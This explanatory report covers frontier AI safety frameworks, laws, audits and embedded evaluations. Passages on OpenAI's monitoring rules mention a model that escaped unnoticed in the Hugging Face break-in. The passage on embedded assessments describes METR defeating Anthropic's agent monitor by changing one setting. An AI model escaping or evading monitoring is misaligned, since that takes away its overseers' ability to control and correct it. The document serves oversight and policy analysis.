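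Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate this kind of policy, gave a reason that matters more for testing, which was that the old commitments created pressure to understate a model's abilities in internal risk assessments, with little benefit to safety. If a high score obliges a company to stop work, everyone who interprets the score has a reason to find it less alarming. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, it questioned again only the people whose answers suggested danger. Such pressure could distort this kind of assessment, though there is no evidence that it did here. Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure while keeping the commitment, by letting outsiders make the judgement.

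Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepted much of Anthropic's logic that withholding one dangerous model does little good if a rival releases another. He objected to the policy's claim that Anthropic "cannot" make certain commitments alone, arguing that it had chosen not to, and he read the change as an admission that voluntary commitments do not work. The condition that replaced the old promise is hard to check because outsiders rarely know how good each company's unreleased models are. Anthropic can still delay a launch, as it did in November, but it would no longer break a promise by going ahead.

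OpenAI began its next revision under more pressure. In April 2025 it had written that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Instead, it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical under the existing framework on 1 September 2026 and launched the model two days later. Because the framework had left the safeguards for a Critical model to be specified later, OpenAI had to work them out while the model was awaiting release.

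In August, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing framework and covered training as well as deployment. The Hugging Face break-in had exposed a gap in its monitoring, which focused on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. Rules that apply only once staff recognise a dangerous ability do not cover a model whose abilities they have underestimated.

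OpenAI's new monitoring rules partly address this. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff who want to stop therefore don't have to prove that the danger is real. A company could write a release rule the same way, so that by default it holds back the model while a test result is unresolved.

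If a company changes its framework while a model is close to a threshold, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company is learning or making an exception for itself. So far OpenAI's changes have mostly added restrictions. The new framework will be easier to judge if OpenAI publishes it with a list of every requirement it has removed and the reason for each.

### Scoring 12 companies' frameworks

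In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed 12 companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, weighted the criteria by importance, and averaged the results across four equally weighted areas. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

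| Area | Highest score | Median | Score for combining every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%. The researchers consider risk analysis the weakest area, because even the companies' best practices combined would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of danger not already on their lists, and no company scored above 30% on measures against loss of control.

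All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, but ten scored at least 50% on describing how they decide whether to proceed with a model. Their frameworks are clearer about who makes a decision than about what result would stop a launch.

The scores depend on the researchers' choices, since they took their criteria from much older industries and set the weights themselves. They judged only what the frameworks promised, so a company with good practices but a thin document would score badly. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which was in place before the company dropped the pause commitment.

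The study also compares versions of the companies' policies. Google DeepMind's second framework had a threshold for a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. In the third version, the threshold is only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the company can use comparisons with rivals' risks to justify a deployment. xAI's revision replaced many firm statements with "may". The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic had explained its February 2026 revision at length. An explanation gives critics specific reasons to dispute, even if the commitment is still weaker.

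### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn some of these promises into duties, but none of the four main instruments requires a company to withhold a model because of a particular benchmark score.

| Instrument | Tests | Publication | Outside evaluators | Enforcement | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Evaluations for systemic risks | Reports to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries in some cases | Required, with exceptions | European Commission, under the AI Act | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
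| California's SB 53 | Each company describes its own | Framework, and a report by each model's launch | Must disclose their role, but need not use any | State attorney general | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Each company describes its own | Safety protocols | Not required | State attorney general | None in the final version |
| White House Accord | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | No known duty | Auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary | None of its own |

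The European code has the strongest rules on outside testing. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must also give evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, and must not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts without permission. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, more time than many outside evaluators have had.

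The EU's AI Act binds companies that sell models in the EU. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained these enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

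California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses the failures of 2025 more directly. By the time a large developer launches a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have broken this rule. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

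A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the meaning of "violation" is legally unclear. The deterrent is roughly

expected fine = probability that the state proves a violation × size of the fine

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is about 26 minutes' revenue, while the maximum European fine is about 11 days' revenue. If the chance of California proving a violation is one in four, the expected fine is $250,000, and delaying a launch by a week could easily cost more. A lawsuit would bring bad publicity and make the company's records available to a court, which may worry the company more than the fine.

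Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also encourages them to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which SaferAI's researchers found less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. If courts treat only the compliance document as the legal framework, a company could break a promise it made only in its other framework without being fined. No court is known to have ruled on this.

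Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess the developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that rule was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

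The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, relies on voluntary promises. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose auditors before it is clear what the auditors should check. The accord gives the government no legal power to hold back a model, but a White House request can be enough to delay one, as it was when OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6.

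Illinois's SB 315 has a stronger audit rule, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to check their compliance. Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

### Whether regulation has delayed launches

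Companies often warn that rules will keep new models from the public. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

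The researchers found 68 delays or non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

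These figures give little support to the claim that safety testing rules delay launches in Europe. Most of the delays had nothing to do with tests for weapons or deception, and GovAI generally found fewer delays over time. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to either market. The longest delay for a model that was top-ranked at the time was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU, though developers there could use the model through Anthropic's API from the start.

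The method cannot detect a delay that affects every country. If a European rule led a company to test for three more weeks and then launch everywhere at once, GovAI would count no delay. The study uses the United States as its baseline, so it cannot measure the effect of California's law. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation, and points out that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models.

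### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

When a law requires a company to follow its framework, someone has to check whether it does. A benchmark score cannot establish whether the company complied, because it does not show whether staff discarded earlier runs, whether anyone reads monitoring alerts, or whether the chief executive saw the result before approving the launch.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify companies' safety claims and check their practices against their own policies and the law. Auditors would examine security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as the models. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception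 by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would have more access and rely less on the company's statements.

They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. That would be a large improvement on a system card that describes a model's safeguards on one day. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR and Apollo, which could get more work from such a system, but that does not make their arguments wrong.

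Evaluators have already begun working inside companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing the model from outside would have had little chance of finding it.

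In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could ask staff how they had assembled the data, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts when the first had gaps. But being on site did not give them enough access, because they could not question the model or inspect the infrastructure data directly. There was also so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

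Both companies have since promised longer arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announces that METR, Apollo and two groups that study how AI models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire, will assess models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. With the right access, evaluators like these could also check for selective reporting by comparing the number of times staff ran a test with the number of results in the system card.

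Companies object that evaluators working inside their offices will learn trade secrets, sometimes by overhearing a conversation. Other industries manage this risk, and Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as company-owned computers, supervised access and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Senior bank examiners in the United States face a one-year restriction on paid work for banks they have supervised. With rules like these, an evaluator might pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

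Legal exposure is harder to avoid. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order the same for an evaluator's notes. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that opens its records takes on a legal risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing. A law requiring every large developer to undergo assessment would remove that disadvantage.

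Companies that take in outside evaluators have to vet them and give them staff time, although they do much of the same work whenever they hire someone. Evaluation organisations may find the arrangement harder, because few have the skills and each person they place inside a company is unavailable for testing models before launch. Governments and companies that want both placements and pre-launch testing will probably have to pay for more evaluators.

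The most serious difficulty is keeping auditors independent. An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and one who works beside its staff for months may come to share their assumptions. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and creating a separate body to supervise auditors. They also call for work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

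Control over publication matters just as much. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that let a company withdraw before the findings appear, which may persuade a reluctant company to take part but would also let it suppress the worst reports. Under their main proposals, which are stronger, evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The company could remove only sensitive information and would have to state which of the evaluators' recommendations it intends to adopt. Evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to the board and, if other measures failed, to the government. They still could not stop a launch, but the chief executive would no longer alone decide who hears about the problem.
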